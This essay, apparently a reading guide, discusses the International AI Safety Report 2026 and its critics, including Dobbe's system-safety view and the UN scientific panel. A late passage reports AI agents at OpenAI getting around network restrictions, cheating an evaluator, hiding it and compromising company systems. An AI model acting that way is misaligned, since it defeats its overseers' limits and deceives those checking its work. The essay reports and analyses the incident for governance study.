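The three-hour plan gives more than half of its time in the full report to Chapter 3, because a newcomer to AI governance needs to know both the risks and what people can do about them. It also includes the two sections that BlueDot's club discussed. It skips the section on current capabilities (pages 26–31), which describes the systems of late 2025 and has aged fastest. Readers who care most about biosecurity could replace "Loss of control" with the pages on biological and chemical risks (64–70).

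In the two-day plan, the 133 pages take a little under seven hours. This leaves time on the first day for Toner's essay from the Stanford course, which would take about an hour and covers the arguments between experts in more depth. A glossary after the report's conclusion defines technical terms.

The last afternoon is best spent picking three striking numbers from different chapters and looking up the study behind each one. The reader can then check who took part, what the researchers measured and who paid for the work. This takes longer than reading another summary, but it is good practice for AI governance, where people often quote a number without the conditions that produced it.

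## What do critics say about its consensus, its coverage and its age?

### Consensus

People who promote the International AI Safety Report often make its contributors sound more united than they are. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Bengio's own institute, compared the 2025 Report to the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and called it a "global handbook on AI safety". It also said that governments and international organisations had nominated all 96 experts, when they had nominated 33. The British and French ministers responsible for AI acknowledged in their foreword to that edition that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading, but in the next sentence they promised to keep up the effort "to drive global scientific consensus".

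The contributors themselves wrote that they "continue to disagree" and hoped the 2025 Report might help to build greater consensus. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, including that AI is improving faster than many experts expected, that the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and that risk management is improving but still insufficient. The contributors still differ on how fast AI will improve, how severe the risks may become and how adequate current safeguards will prove. A government would most want answers to these questions, and the last disagreement is in some tension with the finding that risk management is insufficient.

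A report that so many people have to accept may also be blander than the evidence warrants. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mention a possible precedent in climate science, where critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. They think the danger is greatest when a report has to estimate the likelihood of uncertain future outcomes.

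The accusation applies less well to the AI report, because governments have far less say over its wording than over the IPCC's. But scientists can soften a text without help from governments. Bengio and colleagues give no probability for loss of control or for any of the four OECD scenarios, which might be a sign of softening or might equally be an honest response to a wide spread of opinion.

Other passages are fairly blunt. Companies that develop AI reviewed the 2026 Report, yet it states that such companies may have too little incentive to prevent harm to third parties. Despite its mandate, it also comes close to making a recommendation when it says that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The many reviewers seem to have kept numbers out of the text more than criticism. Testing this properly would require the reviewers' comments, which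 remain unpublished.

Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel added a short dissent to the interim report, objecting that its general tone was "excessively negative". The obvious reply is that governments asked for a report on risks. Bengio and colleagues now also state in the executive summary that AI brings significant benefits, but they don't weigh them against the risks.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology comes closest to making the opposite complaint. He thinks the 2025 Report's conclusions didn't go as far as its own evidence supported.

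### Dobbe's case for system safety

A week after the 2025 Report came out, Dobbe (2025) responded in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* from the standpoint of system safety. This engineering discipline treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the software, its operators, its users, their instructions and the organisation they work for. On this view, nobody can judge whether an AI model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

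Dobbe's main criticism is that the 2025 Report confuses safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its makers intended, but reliability is neither sufficient nor always necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

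The 2025 Report's glossary describes a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as an interface or a content filter, and leaves out the people. Anyone who uses this definition will tend to overlook remedies such as staff training, operating rules or a ban on certain uses. The chapter on managing risks, titled "Technical approaches to risk management", concluded that the best available techniques still had serious limitations. Dobbe finds this unsurprising, since changes to a model can't make the system around it safe. Dobbe also argues that hospitals, airlines and other safety-critical users should often choose simpler, specialised software instead, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

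The 2025 Report discusses malfunctions that cause harm that users don't intend. Dobbe objects that developers can foresee a malfunction once they know about it, so they, not users, are responsible for preventing the harm.

Bengio and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism in the 2025 Report. As Dobbe acknowledges, it recommended system safety at the start of its third chapter, although the executive summary left this out. The 2026 Report goes further. Its third chapter, now called "Risk management", opens with ten challenges, many of them institutional. For example, developers keep information about their training data secret, competition rewards speed, laws take years to pass, and firms can move to countries with looser rules.

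The new section on societal resilience starts from a premise Dobbe would share, that risks also arise from a model's interactions with people and institutions. One of its examples is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Dobbe may have influenced these changes. The 2026 Report lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer, and one of its four core writers, Shalaleh Rismani, wrote a paper on hazard analysis with Dobbe in 2024.

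The changes don't fully meet the objection. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as another layer of protection, to catch what technical safeguards miss. Dobbe wants engineers to design the software, procedures and organisation together, and sees the habit of adding layers afterwards as part of the problem.

Dobbe's approach is most convincing where somebody runs the whole system. A hospital can decide who checks an AI's diagnosis and when to ignore it. The approach is harder to apply to a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, because nobody can redesign that system, so the model's capabilities matter a great deal. A newcomer needs to understand both the model and the system around it, but the 2026 Report is still stronger on models than on the organisations that use them.

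Dobbe also complained that the 2025 Report didn't explain how its list of risks was chosen or what might be missing. Knott asked students the same question in the lecture slides on that edition: "How did they decide what went in?" The consultation behind the 2026 Report's narrower scope only partly answers this objection, since the foreword doesn't say whom the team consulted or which risks it considered and rejected.

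### One narrow report or two?

The best case for a narrow scope predates the 2026 Report. Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 expert workshop and concluded that no single body could produce an assessment that was fast, rigorous, comprehensive and politically accepted. A broad report attracts countries that care more about AI's benefits than its dangers, but it also gives them more to argue about, which slows the work. Each IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, and an AI report on that timetable would be useless as a guide to current systems.

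They therefore proposed two reports:

- The UN would publish a broad assessment every few years. Governments would be closely involved in drafting it, so that they would accept the findings.
- Independent scientists would publish a yearly assessment of the risks from advanced AI only. It would resemble the British-led report but include more countries and have a permanent home, perhaps at the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

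Some of the paper's authors were close to the British-led project. Claire Dennis, one of the two lead authors, appears in the 2025 Report's list of secretariat staff, and Kwan Yee Ng helped write both full editions. They were still frank about the interim report's limits. It left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect many people. It drew mostly on high-income countries, and it had no way to use confidential company data or take evidence from the public.

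A narrow scope also favours the concerns of countries that build advanced AI. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. He also says the edition covers "concentration of power", but none of its eight risk sections is about that. Bengio seems to share the concern about concentrated power. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that too little attention goes to the danger that companies will use AI to build monopolies, or politicians to tighten their hold on power. However, the 2026 Report dropped the earlier section on market concentration.

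Leaving such topics out is reasonable if another body covers them well. Bengio and colleagues name the UN Panel as one that should.

### The UN Panel

Bengio's co-chair on the UN Panel is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, so the Panel has two American members even though the US government did not back the 2026 Report.

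The Panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. According to the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, it has seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, wider systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

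The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) restores several subjects that the 2026 Report had dropped. For example, it describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". It also estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. On testing, the Panel comes close to Dobbe's position. It says evaluators must examine the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, and "not the model alone".

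The two reports don't divide the work quite as the Carnegie paper proposed. Pouget and colleagues wanted governments to help write the UN report, warning that a purely scientific UN process might water down the discussion of risks without gaining much political legitimacy. But the UN Panel's scientists have full discretion over their text. The Panel also chose loss of control, a central topic of the International AI Safety Report, for its first short paper on a single issue.

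Agreement between the two bodies may not be independent confirmation. Bengio is involved in both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 Report. The Panel also cites the 2026 Report for several claims, including its account of the evidence dilemma.

The UN Panel's short paper, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out in September 2026. It examines an incident at OpenAI between May and July, in which AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps. The Panel doesn't estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. It presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but doesn't recommend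 any.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's failure as a failure of the model. In their view, OpenAI set the agents up to act as they did by giving them a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. The natural remedy would then be to hold the company liable, but the Panel concentrates on technical controls. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, makes a similar complaint about the July report. In 2019, the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", whereas the UN Panel defines them as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who build them.

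Both criticisms resemble Dobbe's, and Ericson has written a paper with Dobbe, so the criticisms may not be entirely independent. They are also somewhat one-sided. The UN Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Even if a court held OpenAI liable, researchers would still need to know why the agents tried to hide what they had done. But the critics are right that a reader could finish the Panel's work knowing much more about misbehaving models than about who should pay for the damage.

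Newcomers to AI governance will have to look elsewhere for most of the law and politics. The 2026 Report describes instruments such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and explains why it is unclear whether existing liability law can deal with harm from AI. The UN Panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument and finds little evidence of how well they work. To learn who can enforce a rule, what a bill would change or which policy is best, readers need the laws themselves, regulators' guidance and arguments from people who are free to recommend policies. The 2026 Report also has no section on military AI, which the General Assembly barred the Panel from covering.

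### Age

Three of the developments that the 2026 Report highlights on page 10 show how its claims have aged:

| Claim in the 2026 Report | Later evidence | How it reads in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour | Growth rates reported in July 2026 imply tasks of roughly 1 hour 20 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes | Probably much too low |
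| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | Over a billion people use conversational AI every week (July 2026) | True as a minimum, but too low as an estimate |
| Leading systems achieved gold-medal scores on Mathematical Olympiad questions | AI has since solved open research problems | Still true, but no guide to the limits of AI |

The later figure for coding is a projection from the 25-minute tasks that the best agents completed "reliably", which here means 80% of the time. The UN Panel cites a study in which task length doubles every four to seven months, so it would multiply by three to eight in a year. At a 50% success rate, the starting point is just over two hours and the same calculation gives roughly 7 to 16 hours. Comparing an old 80% figure with a new 50% one would make the year's progress look about five times greater than it was, so the success rates need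 to match.

The user figures don't measure quite the same thing either, since one counts users of leading systems and the other counts users of conversational AI. Bengio and colleagues also write, four pages after the figure of 700 million, that "almost a billion" people use general-purpose AI. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from different ways of counting.

The Olympiad result will stay true because it describes an event in July 2025. A newer score would add little, since the systems had already solved five of the six problems. The 2026 Report's statements about what AI can't do have aged worse. One table lists tasks that "most experts agree" are beyond AI, without citing a survey. These include mathematical problems that require novel insight, which AI can now solve, and projects lasting several days, which AI is at least much closer to completing than it was.

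The report's age also affects its judgements about risk. The executive summary's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control predates the incident at OpenAI, which affected real companies. The incident doesn't prove the judgement wrong, since people stopped the agents, and Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The UN Panel's broader definition covers any system that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop. Still, the statement is too old to cite as a description of AI in late 2026.

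Bengio's two-page note on o3, at the front of the 2025 Report, was an earlier attempt to deal with the same problem. In it, he charted the model's scores against those of earlier models and admitted that he, like many experts, had until recently thought one of the tests was out of reach for AI. He listed the risks that the results might affect, including cyberattacks, job losses and loss of control, and pointed out that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world.

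This was a quick and honest solution, and the distinction between test scores and real effects is worth copying. But the note left the main text unchanged, so readers had to work out which passages were out of date. It also covered only the roughly eight weeks between the end of writing and publication. The 2026 Report has no such note, and no Key Update has followed it.
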